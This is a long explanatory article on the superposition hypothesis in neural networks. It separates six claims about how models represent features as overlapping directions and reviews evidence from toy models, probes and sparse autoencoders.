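# Strong and weak versions of the superposition hypothesis in neural networks

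## Activations, features and directions

The superposition hypothesis holds that an artificial neural network can represent many more properties of its input than it has numbers to represent them with, by giving each property its own direction in the space those numbers define and letting the directions overlap a little. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute internally, proposed the hypothesis to explain why single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. The name now covers several claims of quite different strength, which share a small vocabulary.

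Each layer of a neural network turns the list of numbers it receives into another list, called the layer's activation for that input. An activation with m entries is a vector, h, which one can picture as a point in m-dimensional space. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked with Pythia-70M, a small language model in which m is 512, so every word or word fragment the model reads becomes a list of 512 numbers at each layer.

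In some layers, individual entries are special because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. The most common such function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. These entries are called neurons. Other layers have no such function, so one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get a network that behaves identically. In those layers, there is no reason to expect a single entry to mean anything by itself.

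### What counts as a feature

"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper from which most later work starts, considered three and committed firmly to none:

- Any function of the input. This lets in too much. Cat and car look like two features and "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of them, but all three are functions of the input.
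- Any property a human can understand. This shuts out too much. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical regularity that has no name yet, and that ought to count.
- Any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors turn up in one capable vision model after another, so a curve is a feature.

"Toy Models of Superposition" was written with a particular definition in mind, in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. The paper describes this definition as slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, since checking whether a property qualifies means training a large enough network to find out, and it assumes that features get their own neurons as networks grow.

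Researchers still disagree about what counts as a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things researchers call features, and attributes this to "genuine disagreement" about the right level of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. If researchers can detect "this text is French" in an activation but the network never uses it, then French is a feature under the human-understandable definition but not under the causal one, so people who agree on every measurement could still disagree about whether the network has the feature.

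*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) separates the content of a representation (what it stands for) from its vehicle (what in the network carries it). Using "feature" for the content, the property itself, and "direction" for the vehicle helps clear up some of the confusion.

### Directions, sparsity and interference

A direction is a fixed line through activation space, which one can write as a vector w of length 1. Suppose that feature 1 is present with strength f₁, feature 2 with strength f₂, and so on for d features. If the network represents them linearly, the activation is the sum of the directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature:

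h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d, or h = Wf for short,

where f is the list of strengths and W is the matrix whose columns are the directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks do in fact represent features this way. Its most famous support comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if there were one direction for gender and another for royalty. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear. Working out from raw text whether a passage is sarcastic may take any amount of nonlinear processing.

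The simplest way to read a feature from h is to take the dot product of h with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Elhage and colleagues consider this a reason to expect networks to represent features as directions, because a neuron in the next layer already computes a weighted sum of its inputs and can pick out a direction in a single step.

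A space of m dimensions can contain at most m directions at right angles to one another, but it can contain far more that are almost at right angles. For any fixed tolerance, the number of these grows exponentially with m. They are also easy to find by picking directions at random. In 512 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of magnitude about 1/√512, or 0.044 (identical vectors would give 1), which puts them within two or three degrees of a right angle.

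Near-orthogonality is not enough on its own, as the dot product shows when written out:

wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, summing over every other feature j.

The sum is the interference, the error in reading one feature caused by other active features with overlapping directions. Each term is small, but there may be many of them. With random directions in 512 dimensions and k other features active at strength 1, the terms typically add up to about √(k/512). For 20 active features that is 0.2, which a network could tolerate. For 512 it is 1, as large as the signal. The hypothesis therefore also requires features to be sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any one input. That is plausible for language, where most words have nothing to do with, say, Martin Luther King.

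Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, represent three features in two dimensions with directions 120 degrees apart, so the dot product between any two directions is −½. If strengths are never negative and only feature 1 is active, with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative readings to zero leaves t, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths for any t.

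When two features are active at strength t, the readout gives t/2 for each, half the correct value. If at most two features are known to be active, a better readout could recover the correct strengths from the activation, because every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring feature vectors. When all three features are active at strength t, their vectors cancel and h is zero, which is also the activation for an input with no features. No readout can distinguish these two inputs.

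### The 2022 toy model

Whether training would ever produce such an arrangement is a separate matter, and it is the one Elhage and colleagues set out to test. They invented the features so as to know the right answer in advance. Each input is a list f of d numbers, and each number is zero with probability S and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than d, and then tries to restore it:

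h = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads each feature along the direction in which it stored it, and b is a list of learned offsets. Training adjusts W and b only to minimize the squared difference between f and f′, with each feature's error weighted by an "importance" that the experimenters assign.

A version trained without the ReLU keeps the m most important features, gives each its own dimension and drops the rest, however sparse the inputs are. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. For example, when five features of unequal importance are always present, a network with two dimensions stores the top two at right angles and ignores the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Larger versions, such as 20 features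 in five dimensions, follow the same pattern, and the less important features start sharing dimensions before the most important ones do.

The reason is that rare features seldom meet. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A network could store one feature and always report the other as absent, for an average squared error of p. Or it could store both along one line, pointing opposite ways, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and read a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2. That fails only when both are on, for an error of 2p². At p = 0.1 the comparison is 0.02 against 0.1 in favour of sharing, and the advantage vanishes at p = 0.5. (The baseline is a little unkind. Guessing the missing feature's average instead of zero brings its error down to p(1 − p), and the crossover moves to one in three.)

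In the larger models, too, when data is very sparse, nearly every input with any active features has just one. A negative overlap then causes no error, because the ReLU sets the resulting negative value to zero, and a slightly negative offset in b removes small positive overlaps as well. This explains the opposed pairs and the fan of three. Elhage and colleagues trained on 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions and measured the fraction of a dimension each feature received. The values clustered at one half for opposed pairs, two thirds for triangles, and three quarters for tetrahedra.

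Elhage et al. wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that their networks show superposition can happen, but that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected real networks to have superposition, and also to have some neurons that respond to one feature and others that respond to several, as in a variant of their model. They were "much more uncertain" about the geometry, which they called almost too elegant to be true.

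The basic superposition experiment uses independent features, but real features often occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on lists recording which of 10,000 common words occur in passages from Wikipedia. When the layer was narrow, or when training penalized large weights, the network gave related words neighbouring directions, so an active "December" feature strengthened the readout of "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months formed a circle. The description of interference as noise to filter out therefore applies to independent, sparse features, while interference between correlated features can help the readout.

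### Polysemantic neurons are not the same thing

Elhage and colleagues' best check of their toy model against real networks was that its predictions agreed with earlier observations of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties. In the image classifier InceptionV1, the share of such neurons rises in later layers, where features are presumably rarer, as the toy model would predict. Polysemantic neurons are certainly common. Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision neurons that fire for both poetry and dice. It also mentions an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the neurons of the older model GPT-2, which captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons.

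Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, some neuron has to serve more than one feature. Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, however. Suppose two neurons represent two features, with one neuron for each. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, feature 1 points along (1, 1)/√2 and feature 2 along (−1, 1)/√2. Both neurons now respond to both features, so they are polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere, and reversing the rotation recovers the original arrangement exactly.

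This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by feature directions rather than neurons. They adopt the definition of Prieto and colleagues, under which a set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and a single decoder can recover all their values to within a stated tolerance. The older definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* amounts to having more features than dimensions. Two features stored 80 degrees apart in a plane overlap, so they can meet the newer definition, but they don't meet the older one because the plane has a dimension for each.

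Chan describes three ways for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition. The rotated case, in which the features are orthogonal but not aligned with the neurons, is an instance of one of them. Training may stop at a good enough solution that happens to mix features within neurons, it may merge two correlated features into one neuron, or the computation may require neurons that mix features. For example, a small network can multiply x by y by approximating (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, and its neurons will then respond to both inputs although there are only two quantities to represent.

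Another possibility is that the network does not store the information as directions. Chan cites an experiment in which the company Conjecture multiplied the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by a constant. This sometimes changed the label the network gave an image, in one case from cougar to fire screen. If a direction stood for a property and the distance along it only for strength, rescaling should not change the label. Chan doubts that this result extends to modern language models, which normalize their activations differently.

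Finally, a network might memorize its data through something like a lookup table, using a dense binary code in which no component corresponds to a feature in any ordinary sense. Chan thinks the known constructions of this kind are too contrived for training to find. He does not claim to have found a real network that is polysemantic for any of these reasons, and he suspects that superposition causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity people observe. Still, counting polysemantic neurons is not enough to show that a network is in superposition.

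### How a sparse autoencoder is built

In the toy model the experimenters know the features and can look up the directions in W. In a trained language model they know neither, and have only a large collection of activations. The usual tool for recovering directions from these is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to study. Cunningham and colleagues built theirs as follows, with h again standing for the activation:

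c = ReLU(Mh + b)

ĥ = Mᵀc = c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … + c_n g_n

The rows of the matrix M, written g₁ to g_n, are the learned directions, which together form the dictionary. The n numbers in c are the strengths with which the autoencoder uses these directions on this input. A direction together with its strength is called a latent. (The b here is a new set of offsets, unrelated to the toy model's.) Experimenters set n to a multiple R of m, so R = 2 with 512-entry activations gives 1,024 directions. The toy model compresses many features into few dimensions and is trained to recover them, whereas the autoencoder starts with the compressed activation, expands it into many latents and compresses it again.

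Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖c‖₁

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the strengths. Because every unit of strength adds to the total, the autoencoder does best by rebuilding each activation from a few directions and leaving the other latents at zero. The rows of M must keep length 1. Without that rule, training could lengthen the directions and shrink the strengths to match, which would reduce the penalty without making anything sparser.

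The experimenters choose both R and α, so they set the size of the dictionary and largely determine how many latents are active on a typical input. The training data consist only of activations from the network under study, and the objective does not depend on what that network's later layers do with h.

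## Six claims made under the name of superposition

A low reconstruction error is evidence about a layer's activations, but it doesn't show what the network does with them. Researchers often use "superposition" to mean more than a property of the activations. The term covers at least six different claims, and an easy way to tell them apart is to take one feature, "this text is French", and ask what evidence each claim would require.

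### One feature followed through the claims

The reconstruction claim holds that sparse sums of many near-orthogonal directions closely match a layer's activations. This can be tested by training a dictionary with more directions than the layer has dimensions, running it on new text, and checking for a small reconstruction error, few active latents and little overlap between directions. The claim could be true even if no direction corresponded to anything a person could name, though one would expect some direction to become active on, for example, French passages.

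According to the readability claim, a simple readout can recover each feature's value from the activation. To test this for a feature that represents French, one can label passages as French or not, fit a readout (called a probe) to the activations for some of them, and test it on the rest. The passages need to vary because other active features cause interference. A probe that works on French news might fail on a French contract, or on an English recipe full of French words.

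The use claim is that later layers read these directions and act on them. Testing it requires changing the activation along the French direction and checking whether the rest of the network responds, which a probe doesn't do. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removed the two latents most specific to a given language and found that the model's next-word predictions worsened much more on text in that language than on text in others. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, removing several French latents together worsened predictions on French text by more than the separate removals would suggest, but this did not happen with other languages. So later layers depend on something along those directions, though these experiments don't show what they do with it.

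Under the computation claim, the network also computes new features from overlapping ones, and more of them than it has neurons. Suppose a layer combines "French" and "legal" into "French legal prose". One would have to show that a linear readout can recover the combined feature after the layer but not before it, and that the neurons responsible also produce many other features at the same time. A neuron that produces only one feature would not count. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows neurons in Pythia-70M that each respond to one language context. Such a feature has a direction, the neuron's own axis, but no other feature shares it. The same paper gives examples of compound words in superposition in the larger Pythia-1B, so the arrangement is not the same everywhere.

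The format claim is that the network represents every feature it uses as a single direction. French could confirm this for only one feature, and even that case is unclear. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes French-specific latents that respond to word parts, verb endings and basic function words in layers 5, 8 and 9, and to phrase boundaries, sentence structure and the flow of conversation in layers 11 to 14. One could conclude that French is several features, each with its own direction, or that it is one feature without a single direction. The choice depends on how one defines a feature, so these observations don't settle it.

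The last claim, completeness, is that the directions and their interactions account for everything the network does. Justifying it would require a list of directions, and rules for how they combine, that predicted the network's behaviour on any passage, even under interventions nobody had tried when the list was made.

### Strong in number, strong in role

People call versions of the hypothesis "strong" for two unrelated reasons. One is how many of a network's features the version covers, which is the sense Lewis Smith used in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He split the linear representation hypothesis into a weak reading, on which "some or many" of the features a network uses are directions, and a strong reading, on which "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. He thought there was considerable evidence for the weak reading but called the strong one much more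 speculative, since finding many linear features reveals little about how the network handles the rest. He also doubted the strong reading because a network may have knowledge that it doesn't represent explicitly anywhere.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) restates the two readings as "some" and "all", leaving out Smith's parenthetical "the vast majority". A single feature laid out in a circle, as some language models appear to arrange the days of the week, refutes "all" but not "the vast majority". To refute the latter, one would need to count the features a network uses and find what share of them are directions, which nobody can do while the definition of a feature is in dispute.

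Claims can also differ in strength by the role they give the directions. The claim that French is present in the activation is weaker than the claim that later layers use it, which is weaker than the claim that the computation is organized around directions like it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience to make finer distinctions. They separate the information a layer represents from the information later stages use, whether a component matters causally from what job it does, and the individual jobs from how they depend on one another.

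Hu and colleagues use zebra finches to show how a component can matter without its function being clear. Silencing a certain song region disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. They infer that sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so it is a poor guide to what the region itself does. Removing the French latents from Gemma is ambiguous in the same way. It would worsen predictions of French text whether those latents carry a general signal that the text is French or only raise the odds of certain word endings. Distinguishing these explanations would require a test for which they predict different results, such as whether the removal also affects the model's replies in English to questions about which language a passage is in.

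A claim can be strong in number but weak in role, or the reverse. For example, one could claim that a probe can read every property linguists have named from some layer, but that the network uses none of them. One could also claim that the network processes French through one direction, but does nothing else that way. Among the six claims, the format claim is strong in number, the use and computation claims are strong in role, and the completeness claim is strong in both. A catalogue of ten thousand interpretable latents is therefore evidence about number, but provides little evidence about role.

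### Whether each direction has one meaning

Smith identifies a further assumption that often accompanies the others without being stated. His "monosemanticity assumption" is roughly that every variable the network represents will have a single meaning in a good description of the model. In practice, a person is supposed to be able to state this meaning by looking at the direction in isolation, as with "French" or "the Golden Gate Bridge".

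The claim that features have human-readable meanings is logically independent of the claim that features are directions. Suppose a network repeats an internal procedure several times and counts the repetitions. The count could lie along one direction that later layers read, as the use claim requires, and still correspond to nothing in the input or the output. Nobody would understand it without understanding the procedure. Every feature in that network could be a direction, even though some directions had no human-readable meaning. Conversely, a network whose variables were all familiar, like the day of the week, might store them along curves.

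"Single meaning" is also hard to define. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler. He also reports that some latents in small Pythia models seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but that many of them appeared to have a narrower role when he examined the texts that activated them most. He does not conclude that the narrower reading was correct within the circuit he was studying. He credits Wittgenstein for his view that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, so that meaning need not be the same everywhere.

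The assumption causes a practical problem in evaluating dictionaries. Researchers commonly grade a dictionary by how easily someone can describe each latent from the texts that activate it, so a direction holding a loop counter would score badly even if the network relied on it constantly.

### Two published scales

Two surveys from September 2026 grade claims about features by role, and they draw the lines in different places. Shi and colleagues use six levels:

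- Representation: some decoder working from the activation predicts the feature better than a stated guess that ignores the activation.
- Accessibility: a decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance. They measure this by R², the share of the feature's variance that the decoder accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.
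- Identification: the researcher recovers the directions themselves from a sample of activations, up to their order, sign and scale.
- Functional substitution: swapping the activation for its reconstruction leaves the behaviour of the rest of the network intact.
- Causal deployment: intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway that the claim names.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the account predicts the results of internal and behavioural changes to which nobody fitted it.

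Lee and colleagues need only two categories. They ask whether a feature becomes linearly decodable between the input and the activation, which they call the formation of a representation, and whether the computation from the activation to the output uses that feature. They argue that much of the literature conflates the two, citing probe results as if they showed that the network uses the feature.

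Accessibility is close to the readability claim, and causal deployment is close to the use claim. The formation half of Lee and colleagues' scheme is accessibility restricted to linear decoders. Neither survey has a level for the format claim, because both scales grade the evidence about a given feature and the format claim is about all features. Faithfulness is the closest level to the completeness claim, but an account can be faithful about French without covering arithmetic.

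The split between formation and use leaves out identification, which matters because a probe finds only one of possibly many directions that separate French from other text. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed the weights of a probe for true and false statements into sparse-autoencoder latents and found that the latents most aligned with the probe need not be the ones driving the model's behaviour. A probe can therefore correctly detect that a model represents a property but give the wrong direction for it.

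The schemes also differ on whether a feature must be readable to be used. Lee and colleagues define use only for a feature that has already passed the formation test. Shi and colleagues state that their levels do not form a chain of implications, and that a later layer may use a feature without reconstructing its value to the specified tolerance. Shi and colleagues have the stronger position, and the disagreement affects real experiments, as the cases below show.

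### Which claims follow from which

The six claims run from reconstruction to completeness, but apart from two cases, a later claim almost never entails an earlier one. The computation claim entails the use claim for the overlapping features involved, because a network that computes new features from overlapping ones must be reading the overlapping ones. The completeness claim also entails the use claim, because directions can't account for what a network does without affecting it.

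Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) divides the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that a layer embeds features linearly and the claim that a linear readout can recover them. When k features are active out of d, a width of about k log(d/k) is enough for a nonlinear decoder. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs a width of at least about (k²/log k) log(d/k) to handle every combination of active features. Ignoring constants, the second width is larger by a factor of k/log k, which is around 20 for 100 active features. If a layer's width lies between the two, its activations can be sparse sums of directions that no linear probe reads correctly on every input. For the same reason, the format claim doesn't guarantee linear readability either.

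Nor does reconstruction entail use. Smith repeats an observation by Leo Gao of OpenAI that a wide enough dictionary could simply devote one direction to each data point. It would rebuild every activation on which it was trained from a single latent and reveal nothing about the network. A smaller case of his is more instructive. Imagine a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape, all at right angles and of length 1. A red circle has the activation r + c. Written with the true directions, that takes two latents at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. A dictionary with nine directions, one per combination, needs a single latent at strength √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, and the penalty on total strength favours the wrong one. (The nine directions overlap heavily, with a dot product of one half between "red circle" and "red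 square", so a strict demand for near-orthogonality would rule them out. The usual training objective makes no such demand.)

Conversely, readable features don't imply that a sparse reconstruction exists. A layer could have a direction for French and a hundred others like it while the rest of the activation was dense and had no such structure.

Experiments have tested the step from readability to use more directly than the other steps. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one attention head to continue strings of nested brackets. At each closing bracket, the model has to find the matching opener. Probes could estimate how deeply nested a position was, and on the harder versions of the task their estimates correlated at about 0.67 with the true depth. Removing the part of the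 activation that the probe relied on did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opener reduced accuracy on long-distance pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link reduced it by 0.014.

Sharma and colleagues showed that the network can do without those directions, but not that it never uses them. They report that other interventions, on the vectors that determine where attention goes, suggest that the same geometry does contribute to the routing. So this isn't quite a clean case of a feature that is readable but unused.

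Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give cleaner examples of both information that can be decoded but has no causal effect and information that has a causal effect but is hard to decode. They trained a vision transformer to count the black shapes in an image. The model has one activation for each patch of the image and one for a summary token, which determines its answer. In the final layers, a probe on a patch containing a shape gives the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activation with one from another image leaves the answer unchanged. This is inevitable at the very end of the network, because no later computation uses the patches. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches do poorly, but moving one shape's activation from an image with two shapes into an image with one changes the model's answer from 1 to 2.

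So later layers can depend on activations from which a linear probe recovers little, which conflicts with any definition that makes readability a condition of use. A transplant replaces the whole activation, so it shows only that something in the patch matters, not necessarily a direction for the count. With three or four shapes in the image, transplants usually recovered only part of the right number. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found a similar mismatch for a language model's inference about how expert its conversation partner was. The partner's expertise was most readable at layer 8 but had no effect there, while the layers that mattered carried little decodable signal. The study used one model and 28 base conversations, so it illustrates the mismatch more than it establishes it for language models in general.

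A network can use features stored in superposition without computing new ones in superposition. For example, it could read the French direction and raise the probability of French words by a weighted sum. Storage also requires a much smaller layer than computation. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit on certain families of yes-or-no functions. A layer needs only on the order of log d dimensions to store d answers, but m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m of them, given limits on depth and parameters. A layer could therefore store many more features than it has dimensions without computing more features than it has neurons.

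Smith writes that the strong linear representation hypothesis and the single-meaning assumption together imply that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. This doesn't seem to follow. A French review of a German film and a German review of a French film both contain "French", "German", "review" and "film", and the four directions have the same sum in any order. A network that distinguishes the two texts must have something more, whether extra directions for combinations such as "French review" or some way of binding one feature to another. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) calls the bare sum a "bag of features" and points out that most computer programs use far more intricate data structures. Even a complete catalogue would list what the network represents but not what it does with it, so the completeness claim has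 to mention interactions.

Most surprisingly, completeness, the strongest of the claims, doesn't entail reconstruction, which is supposed to be the weakest. If a network has one neuron for each feature and no overlap, its directions and their interactions might account for everything it does, even though it has no superposition. Completeness doesn't entail the format claim either, if the day of the week counts as one feature and the network represents it with two directions.

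### Why "some features" cannot be refuted

Smith's weak reading is hard to falsify. If researchers find a feature that is not a direction, a defender can reply that the hypothesis only covers some features. Lee and colleagues make this criticism and conclude that the weak version is the hardest to test. Confirming it in one case also tells us little about others, because showing that sentiment is linear in one model doesn't show that gender is linear in the same model or that sentiment is linear in its successor.

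This matters because researchers build on the hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. In their classification, by far the largest group uses the hypothesis as a reason to choose linear tools such as probes, sparse autoencoders or steering.

Their remedy is to tie each claim to a named case. One fixes a model M, a location l inside it, a distribution D of inputs, and a feature, specified by a rule y(x) that gives its correct value on each input x, a measure of error ℓ and a tolerance ε. Writing h(x) for the activation at l, the feature is linearly represented there if some weights W and offsets b satisfy

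average over D of ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε.

The network uses the representation if a specified intervention on h also produces the corresponding change in the model's output. For a claim about French, one might specify Gemma 2 2B, the output of its twelfth layer, a collection of web pages half of which are French, and a maximum error rate of 2%. If the best linear readout gets 5% of those pages wrong, the claim is false, and no one can rescue it by redefining the feature.

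These details affect results. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogy questions ("a is to b as c is to what") and below 30% on a larger one. They also recall a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes on this model were 62–75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate at telling whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's. Under the new definition these are two features and only the second is linearly represented, so the results don't contradict each other.

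However, the definition allows W to be all zeros, which makes it too easy to satisfy for sparse features, the kind superposition involves. Suppose French makes up one page in a thousand. A readout that ignores the activation and always answers "not French" is wrong 0.1% of the time, so every layer of every network meets the definition at a tolerance of 1%. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem at their lowest level by requiring a decoder to beat a guess made without the activation, and Lee and colleagues' definition needs the same condition.

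The choice of error measure matters just as much. If the tolerance is on R², the number of features is limited however sparse they are. For uncorrelated features, the R² values of the best linear readouts cannot add up to more than m, the number of dimensions, so in 512 dimensions at most 568 features can each reach an R² of 0.9. Two features stored in opposite directions along one line each get an R² of at most one half, as Shi and colleagues calculate. Garg and colleagues instead bound the absolute error of each reading, which allows the number of features to grow exponentially with the width. The two results are compatible because a rare feature varies so little on average that a small absolute error can be larger than its variation. Anyone testing "French is linearly represented" has to choose between these measures, and the choice largely determines whether a linear readout could ever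 show more features than dimensions.

The repaired claim may also be too narrow to be worth making. The superposition hypothesis was interesting because it was general. It offered one explanation for polysemantic neurons across many networks, and it gave researchers reason to expect directions for features they had not yet looked for. A statement about French in the twelfth layer of one model implies nothing about the thirteenth layer. It also involves no other feature, so it cannot express the central idea that many features share a smaller number of dimensions. Even a thousand such statements could all be true of a network in which every feature had its own dimension.

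In the Othello case, the failure of the probe for black and white refuted the narrow claim, and after that the narrow claim gave no reason to look further. Someone who expected the board to be represented linearly in some form still had a reason to try a different description of it, and that description worked. The vague hypothesis was a useful guide to research because one failure did not refute it, but for the same reason it is useless as a claim to test.

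One can recover some of the generality by making the claim about a population of features instead of one. The model, layer, data, kind of readout and tolerance stay fixed as before, but one now lists properties without looking at the network and claims that at least 80% of them will pass. A counterexample can no longer be dismissed, because it counts against the 80%. To make the claim about superposition again, one can use what Shi and colleagues call the packing degree, which is the number of features that a single decoder of the stated kind can recover at once, divided by the number of dimensions. The packing degree cannot exceed 1 in a layer without overlapping directions. This version is general and can fail, but the result applies only to the listed properties, and a list that people write will favour properties they have words for.

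The remaining claims also become testable once someone fixes the model, the layer and the data. These are the observations that would count against each:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | On fresh activations the error stays large unless the sum uses a large share of the directions at once |
| Readability | The best readout of the stated kind misses the tolerance, or does no better than a guess that ignores the activation |
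| Use | Changing the activation along the direction has no effect on later layers, and no other component is compensating |
| Computation | Each new feature has neurons to itself, or the layer produces no more features than it has neurons |
| Format | A feature that the network demonstrably uses does not lie along any single direction |
| Completeness | Two inputs have the same strength on every listed direction and the network treats them differently |

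## The weak claim: activations as sparse sums of many directions

Testing the reconstruction claim requires a measure of how closely a sparse sum matches an activation. Researchers mostly use two.

### Two scores for a reconstruction

One score is the explained variance, which is R² for the whole activation instead of a single feature. With ĥ for the reconstruction and h̄ for the average activation,

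explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The reconstruction score means little without the number of latents active on a typical input. Any 512 directions at right angles can reconstruct a 512-entry activation exactly if all of them can be active at once, so the weak claim is about how high the score gets when only a few are active.

Explained variance counts errors of the same size equally, whether or not later layers use the part that is wrong. To compute the other score, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and run the rest of the network on it. The resulting rise in the model's loss, its average error at predicting the next word, shows how much the reconstruction left out that later layers use. When Cunningham and colleagues did this at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, the model's perplexity on a large collection of text rose from 25 to 40.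 A perplexity of 25 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

Papers often convert the rise in loss into a share of "loss recovered", which compares it with the rise caused by replacing the activation with zeros. This can make a poor reconstruction look good. Suppose the reconstruction raises the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, which raises its loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) from 3.22 to 3.69. Suppose also that zeroing the layer makes the model assign equal probability to all 50,000 tokens, the words and word fragments it reads and predicts, for a loss of 10.8. The reconstruction then recovers (10.8 − 3.69)/(10.8 − 3.22), or 94% of the loss, even though perplexity has risen by 60%.

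Neither score depends on whether the individual directions are right. Smith's nine-direction dictionary for coloured shapes would get full marks on both.

### The dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

The claim became credible as researchers trained dictionaries on larger and larger models. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on between 5 and 50 million activations, which took under an hour on one graphics processor. To test whether the latents were interpretable, they had GPT-4 describe each one from the texts that activated it most, then had a second model use the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. A latent's interpretability score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. The first five latents of one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. On average, the latents' scores were higher than those of random directions and of directions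 found by principal and independent component analysis, two standard ways of decomposing data. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

Two of their findings are less favourable to superposition. First, dictionaries with fewer directions than the layer had dimensions scored about as well for interpretability as larger ones, so the scores are not evidence that there are more features than dimensions. The evidence for that was that larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately. Second, in layers with neurons, many latents never became active. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to interpret, which left fewer usable directions than dimensions.

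Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied that kind of layer in a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents and examined one with 4,096 in detail. They used 8 billion activations for training because more data made the latents look sharper, and they periodically reset latents that had stopped responding.

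One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron is similarly specific to Arabic. The neuron whose activity correlates most with the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons have a coefficient of at least 0.1 in the latent's direction. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start, its dictionary contained a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the Arabic latent in the first. They acknowledge that they picked this latent because it was easy to check, so it shows that such directions exist but is weak evidence about the typical direction.

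They also looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, but found no satisfactory one. An information-theoretic measure failed because it sometimes gave better scores to dictionaries with hundreds of latents active at a time. They settled on a combination of manual inspection, the share of tokens on which latents were active, reconstruction error and tests on toy models. They took no position on whether networks are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that finding the same features in two models supported the former.

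Their choice of a simple autoencoder over stronger algorithms also matters for the weak claim. Finding the best sparse sum for an activation is computationally hard, and a good enough solver might find sums that the network itself cannot read. An autoencoder has about the same power as one layer of the network.

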